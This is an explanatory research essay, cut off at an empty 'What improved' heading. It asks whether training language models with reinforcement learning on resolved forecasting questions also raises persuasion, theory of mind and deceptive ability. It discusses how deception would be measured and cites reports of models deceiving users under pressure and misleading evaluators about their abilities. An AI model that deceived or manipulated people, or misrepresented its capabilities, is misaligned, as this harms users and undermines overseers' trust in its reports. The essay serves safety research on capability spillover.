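# Testing whether reinforcement learning on resolved forecasting questions transfers to persuasion and theory of mind

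## The question and the terms it uses

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to events, such as elections, court rulings and product launches, before their outcomes are known. Researchers have begun to use reinforcement learning (RL) to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to forecast better. The model makes many forecasts, a program scores each one against what happened, and the training strengthens the patterns of reasoning that led to good scores. It is less clear what else this training changes. Many news events are decisions by people, and a model that gets better at predicting decisions might also get better at influencing them.

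A simple experiment would answer the question by comparing a model with a trained copy of it. The copy is trained on a few thousand questions about events that have already happened but that the model has never read about. Both then take the same four tests, which measure forecasting, theory of mind, persuasion and deception. If the copy forecasts better but matches the original on the other tests, only forecasting improved. If its other scores also rise, the training transferred to those skills.

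### Resolved questions and the Brier score

A resolved question is a forecasting question whose outcome was decided after the model's training data ends and is now known to the trainer. One example, from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), is who Ukraine's parliament would confirm as the new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The question comes with a line of background (parliament has scheduled a vote), a source that settles the answer (parliament's official announcement), a date, and the required form of the answer (a person's full name). The answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.

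Anyone who follows Ukrainian politics has known the answer since the day of the vote. But Chandak and colleagues use a model from the Qwen3 family, whose makers froze and released its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) in April 2025. The model therefore has to predict what happened in July 2025, and a researcher can mark its guess immediately instead of waiting for parliament to vote. They train the model on earlier questions and keep questions as late as this one for testing.

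Forecasting falls between tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and tasks without them, such as writing a good essay. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) discusses how to classify it. A forecast can be checked against the outcome, but the outcome depends partly on chance. A forecaster who gave a probability of 0.9 to an event that didn't happen may still have reasoned well, and we cannot distinguish good reasoning from luck using a single result.

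The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

The Brier score has a property that matters for training. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q. The expected score is

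p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change the second term on the right, and the first is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. With a true belief of 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, while rounding up to certainty gives a worse 0.20. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. Forecasting RL is reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for how well its stated forecast matched the outcome. The reward does not depend on a listener, so the model gains nothing directly from being convincing.

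Chandak and colleagues reverse the sign of the Brier score and adapt it to questions without a fixed list of answers. Their model gives one answer and a probability q that it is correct. A right answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². If the correct answer is Yulia Svyrydenko, her name with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.96, and any other name at 0.8 scores −0.64. A probability of zero scores 0 either way. Chandak and colleagues still call this a Brier score, although higher is better in their results.

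### Theory of mind, persuasion and deception

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, and to use this to predict or explain their behaviour. The term goes back to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have it. In *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Nguyen (2025) applies it to language models in much the same sense. The best-known tests concern false beliefs. For example, a woman leaves her keys in a drawer, and her husband hangs them on a hook while she is out. Where will she look first? Answering "in the drawer" requires keeping track of what she believes as well as where the keys are.

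Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether the claim is true or false. Researchers measure it by asking for the listener's opinion before and after. Deception is trying to make someone hold, or keep holding, a belief that the deceiver believes is false. To establish deception, researchers must also compare what the speaker believes with what it is trying to convey.

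Persuasion, deception and theory of mind often occur together. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception in language models, discusses their possible use in political campaigns and fraud, and a good fraudster presumably has all three abilities. Yet each can occur alone. Someone watching a card game may see which player is bluffing and say nothing. A seller who keeps quiet about a cracked engine deceives the buyer without changing the buyer's mind about anything, and doesn't need any particular insight into the buyer.

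Persuasion without either of the others is the least obvious case, and there is some evidence for it. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, discusses a study by Hackenburg and colleagues that measured how far conversations with language models shifted people's views. Whatever strategy the researchers told the models to follow, the amount of information in the conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and tailoring the message to the individual mattered less. Stafford takes this as good news: models persuade much as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. A model could on this account become more persuasive just by having more relevant facts to hand, with no gain in theory of mind and no lie told. (Information content is not the same thing as accuracy, so the finding does not rule deception out either.)

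A single score for "social ability" would be hard to interpret. If a model becomes more persuasive after forecasting RL, the cause might be better knowledge of the world, better knowledge of people or a greater readiness to mislead, and these would call for quite different responses. Theory of mind also comes in more than one kind, since predicting someone's behaviour as an onlooker may draw on different skills from planning how to change it.

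### What counts as a change

A test score reflects both a model's capability, which is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. Safety researchers try to distinguish the two. A model that never lies in a test may be bad at lying, or its makers may have trained it to be honest, in which case it could still be able to lie.

Lukas Finnveden gives an example of this problem in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He cites a test called Web of Lies, in which a model tries to talk people into true or false beliefs. The models of the time seemed significantly better at convincing people of the true ones. Finnveden asked whether this was only because their developers had trained them to be honest. Rohin Shah, who speaks for the team in Finnveden's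 account, answered that he did not know the exact details but that, to his knowledge, they had had no trouble getting the model to lie. If so, the gap reflected a difference in capability. The exchange was informal, but anyone interpreting such a score has to ask whether it reflects the model's ability or its honesty training.

Forecasting RL could change what a model is able to do or what it does by default. A model trained for weeks to produce short, hedged probabilities might answer a request for a persuasive speech with a balanced list of considerations, which would lower its persuasion score even though it could still write the speech. A serious test therefore includes elicitation, meaning prompting, tools or further training that bring out the model's best performance.

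Transfer is a change in an untrained ability caused by training on another task. It does occur for abilities close to the trained task. Chandak and colleagues report that their forecasting training also improved calibration on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the claims to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are true. Persuasion and theory of mind are less closely related to forecasting than calibration is.

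"The effect of the training" can mean either total uplift or specific transfer. Total uplift is the change in a social test score from the starting model to the forecasting-trained model. Specific transfer is the part of that uplift that exceeds the change in a matched control model, which is the same starting model trained on something else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model scores 60 on a theory-of-mind test, the forecasting-trained model scores 66, and a control model trained for equally long on mathematics problems scores 64. Total uplift is 6 points, but specific transfer is 2, because mathematics training alone raised the score by 4, perhaps by teaching the model to reason more carefully in general.

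Specific transfer can also be positive when total uplift is zero. If both kinds of training made the model clumsier in conversation, the forecasting copy might stay at 60 while the mathematics copy fell to 55. Total uplift would then be zero and specific transfer 5 points. A developer deciding whether to release the forecasting model mainly needs the total uplift, since the effect on users is the same whichever part of training made the model persuasive. Specific transfer is useful to a researcher studying whether forecasting in particular was responsible, and to a developer choosing between two training programmes.

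Separability is the claim that forecasting can improve by a useful amount without a meaningful rise in persuasion, deception or theory-of-mind ability. The experimenter has to decide what counts as "useful" and "meaningful" before seeing the results.

### Why the answer matters

In the Forethought essay, Finnveden says he wants AI's epistemic capabilities, meaning its ability to find out and convey what is true, to be high relative to its other capabilities, especially the dangerous ones. He wants AI to be better at persuading people of true things than at persuading them of arbitrary claims, a difference he calls asymmetric persuasion. He suspects, but is not confident, that AI should also be more useful for understanding and predicting the world than for building new technologies, which can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands. Finally, he wants developers to be able to use an AI's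 knowledge for their own goals, so that the AI does not have knowledge that only it can use.

He thinks understanding can advance separately from building because the two depend on different methods. An engineer gets quick feedback from tests and can often write down an exact mathematical model. Someone judging a geopolitical question usually has neither, and must rely on imprecise reasoning and intuition formed from a few cases. Forecasting is one of his central examples of understanding. He recommends having models forecast data they have not seen and iterating to improve them, and he is especially keen on using AI to write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions.

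Finnveden adds that work of this kind favours true persuasion over persuasion in general only insofar as developers look for truth-seeking methods and do not "indiscriminately" improve a model's power to persuade. He had explained the fear behind this condition some months earlier, in *Project ideas* (Finnveden, 2024). He expects AI to become significantly better than humans at persuasion if its capabilities keep growing, partly because a system that talks with people all over the world and trains on those conversations could get far more practice than any human ever has. People's beliefs might then depend less on what is true and more on what those who control the AI want them to believe.

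Others at Forethought are also hopeful about AI forecasting. *Design sketches* (Forethought, 2026) includes "ambient superforecasting", a tool that would answer questions about the future the way a search engine answers queries, at the level of superforecasters, people whose predictions consistently beat those of their peers. Another Forethought essay lists readily available forecasting among AI's potential benefits, and automated propaganda and persuasion among its dangers. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues that much depends on the order in which capabilities arrive. Even a small speed-up could bring a protective tool into use before the danger it protects against, and the paper includes forecasting tools among those it recommends speeding up.

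One developer who has trained forecasting models argues that they are a safer kind of AI. In the developer's view, AI companies are making models riskier by turning them from systems that answer questions into agents that act on their own, partly because nobody had a good training signal for what is true. Developers could train a model to repeat the experts or please the user, but not much else. Forecasting supplies such a signal. The developer thinks a strongly superhuman forecaster that only returned probabilities would be enough to solve most of our problems, more slowly than an AI that acts but with less chance of killing us. The proposal assumes that the forecaster has no connection to outside networks and can only read until it gives its final answer.

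The opposing worry is that a better model of the world includes a better model of the people in it. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant raised an early, related worry in their post *Thoughts on Human Models*, which gives reasons for caution about advanced AI designs that learn to model human values, thinking or behaviour. They wanted safety researchers to start prioritising approaches that work well without such models, according to the *February 2019 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. The main attraction of these approaches is that a system that has learned very little about people is far from being able to manipulate them. The main objection is that a system under human oversight will learn about its overseers, so keeping it ignorant of people could mean giving up that safeguard.

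Nguyen describes the danger in terms of theory of mind, which humans use to deceive and exploit one another. A language model with more of it could deceive in a more targeted way, either for a fraudster or to pursue aims its developers never intended. Nguyen also sees benefits, such as better simulations of human behaviour for social science.

Some resolved questions give grounds for this worry because they require predicting people's choices. Predicting Ukraine's next prime minister, for example, means predicting how politicians will choose. The developer who calls forecasting the safer direction has also trained on personal questions of the form "If I do X, will I regret it?", which concern one particular person's mind. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge in a footnote that optimising a model for one task can produce spillover capabilities on others. They would prefer performance measures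 with little spillover, but add that some spillover need not cancel the benefit.

Spillover may also be hard to see. Finnveden gives the example of an AI trained to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developer would see only the projected prices. Similarly, if a model learned a great deal about people during forecasting RL, its trainer would see a better Brier score but would need separate tests to detect what the model had learned about people.

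## Reasons to expect transfer and reasons to doubt it

The argument for transfer has three premises: many forecasting questions depend on what people decide, forecasting RL improves the knowledge a language model uses to predict those decisions, and the model can use the same knowledge to influence the people making them. If all three are true, a developer who wants only better forecasts will also get a model that is better at persuasion and perhaps at lying.

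How well the premises hold depends on the question. A model might have to forecast whom a prime minister will appoint as finance minister, how many cars a manufacturer will sell next quarter, or whether a hurricane will make landfall in Florida by Sunday.

### The argument for a shared model of people

The first premise clearly holds for the cabinet appointment, because one person decides it. It holds more loosely for car sales. Each purchase is someone's decision, but the quirks of individual buyers mostly cancel out in the total, and a forecaster can do well by looking at interest rates, last year's figures and an expiring tax credit. The premise fails for hurricanes, because nobody decides where they go. A model trained only on hurricane questions should learn nothing about people, so an experimenter might train one copy on weather questions and another on political ones.

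The second premise is weaker than it looks, because the reward favours any method that gives accurate forecasts. To forecast the appointment, a model could work out that the prime minister owes a favour to a rival faction. It could also learn that one newspaper's leaks about reshuffles are usually right, and relying on them might well be more accurate. For car sales, extending last year's trend may be more accurate than any theory of what buyers want.

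Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of theory of mind in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Associative theory of mind maps cues about someone's mental state to the behaviour that usually follows. Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour. Planning theory of mind uses that causal understanding, during an interaction, to plan how to change what someone believes or does. They note that even the standard false-belief test doesn't require the causal kind, since a rule of thumb (people look for things where they last saw them) gives the right answer. Forecasting RL rewards associative and causal understanding equally whenever they produce the same forecast.

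There is also some evidence that models are hard to train to predict other people accurately, even when doing so would help them. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, trained language models on records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders for their armies and all the orders take effect together. Their larger model predicted the next board exactly in 65.1 per cent of cases when given every player's orders, but in only 20.8 per cent when given one player's orders and left to anticipate the other six. Asking the model to predict the other players' behaviour as well raised this only to 22.9 per cent. A model can evidently learn how the game works without learning much about how its players behave, though these models were trained to imitate recorded outcomes, so RL might do better.

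The third premise has a long history in psychology. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) says that theory of mind starts with predicting another individual's next action and planning one's own behaviour around it, which both humans and great apes do. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), a paper on models trained on records of people's movements and activities, argues that a model must represent beliefs and desires to support planning, though it can support prediction without them.

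In the cabinet case, knowing that the prime minister owes a faction a favour could help a lobbyist find an argument to make, but knowing which newspaper to trust would not help. In the car case, knowing that buyers rush to beat the end of a tax credit might help a marketer who can invent deadlines, though the marketer would learn nothing from it about the particular customer in the showroom.

Ni and colleagues also tested directly whether learning to predict helps a model act. They trained one copy of a model to play Diplomacy by imitating 1,000 successful games, and it succeeded in 47.5 per cent of its games, where success meant holding at least its initial number of supply centres after ten phases. A second copy first learned to predict boards from 320,000 recorded moves, and after training on the same 1,000 games it succeeded in 59.5 per cent. However, the prediction stage also taught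 the second copy the rules and what boards look like, which probably explains much of the improvement, since the models remained poor at anticipating opponents. The games also allowed no negotiation, so they did not test persuasion.

### Five routes to a higher social score

Better knowledge of people is one of at least five ways that forecasting RL could raise scores for theory of mind, persuasion or deception. Each leads to different predictions.

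| Route | Scores that should rise | Result that would point to this route |
|---|---|---|
| Better model of individuals | Theory of mind; persuasion of a listener the model can learn about | The persuasion gain shrinks when the model has no information about the listener |
| Better model of crowds and institutions | Picking the message that works best on average; persuasion generally | The persuasion gain is as large without information about the listener, and false-belief scores stay flat |
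| Better general reasoning | All reasoning-heavy tests, including mathematics and logic | A control model trained on mathematics gains as much |
| Better calibration | Tests that score stated probabilities | The share of correct answers does not change |
| Familiarity with long reasoning or tools | Tests that allow long reasoning or search | The gain disappears when the starting model gets practice with the same format and tools |

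The individual route, which the three premises describe, should be strongest after training on questions about particular people's choices. Training on questions about car sales would instead favor the crowd route. A model that had learned how the public reacts to price rises or scandals could write a more persuasive leaflet without being any better at working out what one reader believes. A test in which the model sends strangers a single message would detect this gain in persuasion, but a test built on stories about a few characters would probably miss it.

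Better general reasoning would produce total uplift with little specific transfer. Even training on hurricane questions could have this effect, since it rewards a model for weighing evidence and checking its first guess. If copies of the model trained on hurricanes, government cabinets and mathematics all gain four points on a theory-of-mind test, the gain did not come from the content of the questions.

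Better calibration could raise a model's score on a theory-of-mind test without improving its understanding of people. Suppose a model predicts where a woman will look for her keys and attaches a probability to its answer. After forecasting RL, it might give the same answers with better-chosen probabilities, which would improve its Brier score. An experimenter can check for this by adjusting the starting model's probabilities with a fixed formula, such as pulling them all towards 0.5, and seeing whether this alone reproduces the gain. Better calibration could also make the model more or less persuasive, since listeners may trust a speaker who admits doubt or may find the speech less convincing.

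Forecasting training could raise a model's persuasion score by making it better at using search tools. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) gave six models resolved questions and restricted them to articles published before a simulated forecast date. The models answered 58.7 per cent correctly from memory, 56.6 per cent when asked to build a causal account of events without searching, and 68.8 per cent when allowed to search. These models were prompted, with no forecasting training, but the result suggests that a model trained with a search tool could earn much of its reward by getting better at searching. It would then bring more facts to an argument, and information content predicted persuasiveness in the study Stafford discusses.

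A gain could come through more than one route at once, which would make the routes' predictions harder to tell apart. If a gain persists without tools and is larger than the mathematics control's, it could still come from the individual route, the crowd route, or both. Separating these two routes requires varying what the model knows about its listener.

### Prediction is not intervention

The main theoretical objection is that forecasting a choice does not tell you which message would change it. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what seeing X tells you about Y, intervention concerns what would happen to Y if you made X happen, and counterfactuals concern whether Y would have happened had X been different.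 In his account, information from one level cannot answer questions at a higher level. For example, a company can't learn from sales data alone what would happen if it doubled its prices, because customers may not react as they did to earlier rises.

An invented example shows how this applies to forecasting RL. Across many past reshuffles, prime ministers privately met 50 of 100 candidates beforehand. They appointed 40 of the 50 they had met and 10 of the 50 they had not. Writing P(y | x) for the probability of an appointment given that we see a meeting, we have P(y | x) = 0.8, and a forecaster who says 0.8 for those candidates and 0.2 for the others will score well. But suppose the prime ministers met only their existing favourites, and the meetings changed nothing. If a lobbyist arranges a meeting for a candidate chosen at random, the probability of appointment is

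P(y | do(x)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5,

exactly what it would have been without one. Here do(x) is Pearl's notation for making the meeting happen. A forecaster who believes that meetings win appointments would give the same forecasts on these data as one who knows they don't, and both would earn the same reward. Only the second would give the lobbyist good advice. Nor does a better scoring rule help, since Pearl's argument applies to any objective computed from the observed data alone.

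One reply is that correlations can change. If a new prime minister meets every candidate, a forecaster who still trusts meetings will say 0.8 for all of them. If only half succeed, the expected Brier score is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. Forecasters who mistake a sign for a cause score worse when the sign stops predicting the outcome, so training on varied questions should favour causal understanding.

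Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of a data-generating process from a system's answers alone, provided the system's regret stays low across a large enough set of changes to that process. Regret is how far the system's expected score falls short of the best possible one. The approximation becomes exact as regret falls to zero. The proof covers tasks where the answer does not affect the outcome, such as forecasting resolved questions.

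However, the theorem requires robustness to changes in every relevant variable, in all combinations, and no news archive contains anything close to that variety. The theorem also describes what a robust forecaster must have learned, but does not show that training will produce one. As Richens and Everitt acknowledge, a system cannot learn the causal structure if the training data leave it undetermined. A persuader also needs to know the effects of its own message, which may not have influenced any past appointment.

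Another reply is that a persuader can learn about causes during the conversation. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained purely by imitation on records of an expert. The expert first changed each of five variables to see what it affected, then used the results to maximize a chosen variable. The records never included a case where variable D influenced variable E. When the agent could experiment for itself in systems where D was the main influence on E, it discovered the link and came close to the best possible reward. By analogy, a persuader could ask a question, try an argument and watch the response. But the agent had seen thousands of demonstrations of experiments, and resolved questions contain none. If a forecasting-trained model can experiment this way, it most likely learned how from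 its earlier training on text.

That text also reports many real interventions, which weakens Pearl's objection for language models. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. These experiments assign messages or other treatments and compare the responses, so they measure the effects of interventions. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85. The later version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, including for studies that were not public when its training data ended. However, GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects. Its correlations were also lower on a second collection of larger studies, though still comparable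 to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Predicting which messages persuade is hard even for professionals. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which campaign professionals and laypeople judged 172 messages on 21 political issues. The professionals did no better than the laypeople, and according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, neither group did much better than chance. Expertise did help in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where academics and practitioners beat laypeople at forecasting the effects of seven messages about masks, although every group expected larger effects than occurred. So years of campaign work don't reliably teach people to predict which messages will persuade voters, and there is little reason to assume that training on a few thousand questions about election results would teach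 a model to do it.

The objection therefore still holds in a narrower form. Forecasting RL can reward causal knowledge when it improves forecasts, but it can't directly reward knowing what effect a message would have. Questions about the results of experiments or advertising campaigns would come closer to rewarding that knowledge than questions about who won.

### Base rates, the missing listener and pretraining

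Forecasters often don't need a theory about anyone's mind. If prime ministers appoint the bookmakers' favourite 70 per cent of the time, a model that always says 0.7 gets an expected Brier score of 0.21. This frequency in similar past cases, called the base rate, is usually the easiest thing to learn. But if insight into the prime minister let the model divide the cases equally into those with a probability of 0.9 and those with a probability of 0.5, its expected score would improve to 0.17. Training may not find that improvement, because the difference is small compared with the luck in any single result, and better news searching might capture the same 0.04 more easily. Early progress in training would probably come mostly from base rates and calibration, with social understanding contributing later if at all, so a short training run that showed no transfer would be weak evidence about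 a long one.

A simpler objection is that forecasting involves no listener. A forecasting model gets no practice at holding someone's attention, answering a hostile question or noticing that an argument has failed. Training might therefore make it better at choosing the more persuasive of two messages without helping it persuade more people in conversation. That improvement would still matter to anyone worried about misuse, because a little training on conversations might turn the knowledge into a skill, much as Ni and colleagues' board-predicting model made better use of 1,000 games. Persuasion can also improve without such knowledge. Moore and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 could out-persuade people while showing no sign of planning theory of mind.

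The objection from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, seems stronger, because there is evidence that models infer people's beliefs before any forecasting RL. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting what someone will write next is easier for a model that infers the writer's beliefs and goals, and surveys evidence that language models do this. Nguyen reports more direct evidence from several studies, including *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). Researchers trained simple classifiers to identify what each character in a story believed from a model's internal activity. Altering that activity changed the model's answers to questions about false beliefs.

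The reward carries little information. A yes-or-no outcome supplies at most one bit, so 10,000 resolved questions supply at most 10,000 bits, or about 1.25 kilobytes. The articles that accompany the questions contain far more, but the reward does not depend on remembering them. So little feedback seems more likely to teach a model to use and report what it already knows than to build a new understanding of people.

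Pretraining has not brought models to their limit, however. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual answers from 210 experiments, drawn from a data set of 2.9 million responses. The models' predictions improved meaningfully, even for studies they had never seen. But that training data gave much more information about people, and more directly, than any set of forecasting questions would, and the gain might have come partly from teaching the models to report what they already knew. Careful elicitation of the starting model can help to distinguish new knowledge from better reporting. If the starting model performs as well as the forecasting-trained copy when prompted well, the training probably added little new knowledge, though the trained copy would still be more capable for users who prompt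 less carefully.

### Deceptive ability and honesty

Forecasting RL could make a model both more honest and better at deceiving people. A model gets its best expected Brier score by reporting the probabilities it believes, and it can't improve its score on resolved questions by influencing events, because they have already happened. If this accurate reporting carried over to other tasks, the model would lie less often when nobody asked it to lie. But if training also taught it to judge better what people know and expect, it could more easily choose falsehoods they would believe. Nguyen cites experiments in which language models deceived users under pressure and misled evaluators about the models' abilities.

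A single deception score could hide both changes. Suppose an experimenter gives the model a role in which lying would help it reach its goal, lets it choose whether to lie, and counts the successful lies. In an invented example, the model lies in 40 per cent of conversations before training and deceives the listener in half of those, so it succeeds in 20 per cent overall. After training, it lies in 25 per cent and succeeds in 80 per cent of those, which is still 20 per cent overall. An experimenter who saw only the total would conclude that nothing had changed. Separating the two changes requires testing the model before and after training, once with instructions to deceive and once with the choice left to the model.

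Honesty learned from forecasting may not spread very far. The reward applies only to the number at the end of each answer, so the reasoning before it can be misleading without penalty. The scoring program also compares the forecast with the outcome and does not measure sincerity, so a sincere but ignorant forecaster receives less reward than a well-informed one. This training could produce a model that gives accurate probabilities when asked but behaves as before in a sales conversation, where nobody scores its claims against the facts.

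## Experiments that train models on resolved forecasting questions

In at least six experiments in 2025 and 2026, researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models on resolved forecasting questions, and the models' forecasts improved in all six. Only one team reported how its trained model did on anything besides forecasting, and none measured theory of mind, persuasion or deception. The experiments show what the training rewards, which parts of forecasting it improves, and how well the improvement carries over from one kind of forecast to another.

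### The training loop

The trainer needs questions whose outcomes the model cannot already know. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Chandak and colleagues objected that prediction markets offer too few questions and that yes-or-no answers give noisy rewards, since even bad reasoning is right about half the time. They used one language model to write up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles, and another to discard questions that were ambiguous, backward-looking or unsupported by the article. The remaining 52,183 questions form a data set called OpenForesight. Nearly 45 per cent of the answers are people's names, but some of these questions, such as who will lead the Tour de France after stage eight, require little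 insight into anyone's mind.

Next, the trainer supplies evidence from before the forecast date. Turtel and colleagues attached news headlines to each question, and Chandak and colleagues attached up to five passages from articles. Mantic, a company that competes in forecasting tournaments, had research agents write a summary for each question, as it explains in its March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model search a dated news archive, open articles and run calculations. Their reward trains both the search and the forecast, because a model that finds better evidence usually forecasts better.

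The model then answers the same question between 4 and 16 times in these experiments. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the attempts differ in their reasoning and often in their final probability. A program scores every attempt against the outcome.

Most of the experiments use a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each question, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The adjustment applies to everything the model wrote in an attempt, including its reasoning. Training may therefore strengthen habits that merely accompanied good forecasts, such as a cautious tone, and those habits could show up in tests of persuasion or theory of mind.

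Suppose a model gives an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in four attempts, and the event happens. If we reverse the sign of the Brier score so that higher is better, the attempts score −0.25, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.04. The average is −0.135, so the forecast of 0.8 has the largest advantage, 0.095. Training on a single question can therefore reward overconfidence. Now suppose the model answers many similar questions, and 70 per cent of the events happen.

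| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage | Average after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.115 | +0.185 | −0.025 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.005 | −0.07 |
| 0.7 | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.015 | +0.29 |
| 0.8 | +0.095 | −0.205 | +0.005 | +0.42 |

The fourth column shows that 0.7 does best on average, as it should under a proper scoring rule. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group average only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of attempts, so 0.7 still does best. With four attempts, the expected update is three-quarters as large and in the same direction.

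### Where the reward can go wrong

Standard GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives the last column of the table. This keeps the updates to a similar size from question to question. Bereket and Leskovec showed in 2025 that the division can make a model overconfident about yes-or-no events. Ye and colleagues extended their analysis to questions with more than two outcomes.

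In the example, the four scores have a standard deviation of 0.079 if the event happens and 0.146 if it does not. The Brier score changes slowly near the truth and steeply far from it, so forecasts of 0.5 and above earn more similar scores when the event happens. Dividing by the smaller number magnifies the advantages from those questions, and 0.8 overtakes 0.7. Writing p for the true probability and σ₁ and σ₀ for the two standard deviations, the training now favours a forecast of

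p′ = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

in place of p. With p = 0.7 this comes to 0.81, so the model learns as if 81 per cent of the events had happened. The formula gives back the true probability only if the two standard deviations are equal. Ye and colleagues prove the general version for large groups of attempts that all use the same evidence. They add that the division does not always cause overconfidence, because with several outcomes it can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

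Dividing by the standard deviation did cause overconfidence in practice. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a model, using the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome as the reward, and divided by the standard deviation for only one of them. That copy had a Brier score of 0.779, compared with 0.687 for the other (lower is better), although the two picked the right outcome about equally often. Turtel and colleagues had found a similar effect in 2025. After standard GRPO, 39.3 per cent of their model's forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent without the division.

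All six experiments ended up using a method that omits the division. Keeping the division would train a model to be overconfident as well as to forecast, and overconfidence alone might change the model's persuasion score.

A proper scoring rule can also leave a model with little incentive to guess. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only their version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40 per cent of cases. On a hard question, a correct guess with a stated probability of 0.05 scores just under 0.1, so the model gains little by looking for the right answer. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model's stated probabilities scored worse than zero confidence in every answer would have. They settled on the sum of the two rewards, which cut "Unknown" answers to about 4 per cent. Honest probabilities still give the best expected score under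 this sum, because the added point for a correct answer doesn't depend on the stated probability.

After Turtel and colleagues removed the division, some of their model's answers switched between English and Chinese or broke off into gibberish. For a larger run, they added penalties for foreign-language text, gibberish and missing explanations, along with a possible bonus for the quality of the explanation. The penalties matter for measuring transfer because a model that writes gibberish will do badly at persuasion however well it understands people. The bonus is a bigger complication because it gives the model some practice at explaining itself. If the model later became more persuasive, that practice might be the cause, rather than forecasting.

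### Keeping the outcome hidden

Outcome leakage occurs when information about a question's outcome reaches the model before it forecasts. Training then rewards the model for spotting the leak, and it may learn nothing about governments, markets or people. If such a model showed no improvement on a social test, we could conclude very little about forecasting.

Chandak and colleagues instructed a model to write questions that didn't contain their own answers, but more than 40 per cent of the questions they selected still did. They trained one copy of a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, and its forecasts got worse. A second copy, trained on 30,000 questions with the leaked answers removed, got better. A third copy improved more with only 10,000 questions that had passed every filter, which suggests that careful filtering matters more than a larger data set.

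News is harder to clean. A search engine can filter articles by publication date, but an editor may have updated an old article after the event, and the ranking of the results can reflect what happened later. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of news sites, and supplied only articles from at least a month before each question's resolution date. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in a reusable environment with 1,568 Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. A model forecasting from a given date can search only the articles that had appeared by then. *ALPHABET* uses this environment for training.

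The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. "Will the minister resign before December?" can resolve in June only if the answer is yes. A set of questions resolved by summer would therefore contain too many resignations, and a model could learn that pattern. Turtel and colleagues addressed this by testing only on questions whose original closing date had passed.

Finally, a model can learn about the test period from its training questions. Turtel and colleagues started all their test forecasts after the last training question had resolved. They also showed the model each training question only once, because repeated exposure taught it the outcomes themselves. Mantic's training questions, by contrast, run from August 2024 to December 2025, and its test questions come from a tournament within that period, in the second quarter of 2025. A training question about the autumn could easily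 reveal how something turned out in the spring. The test questions were new to the model, but Thinking Machines' post does not say whether any training question was relevant to their answers.

### What improved

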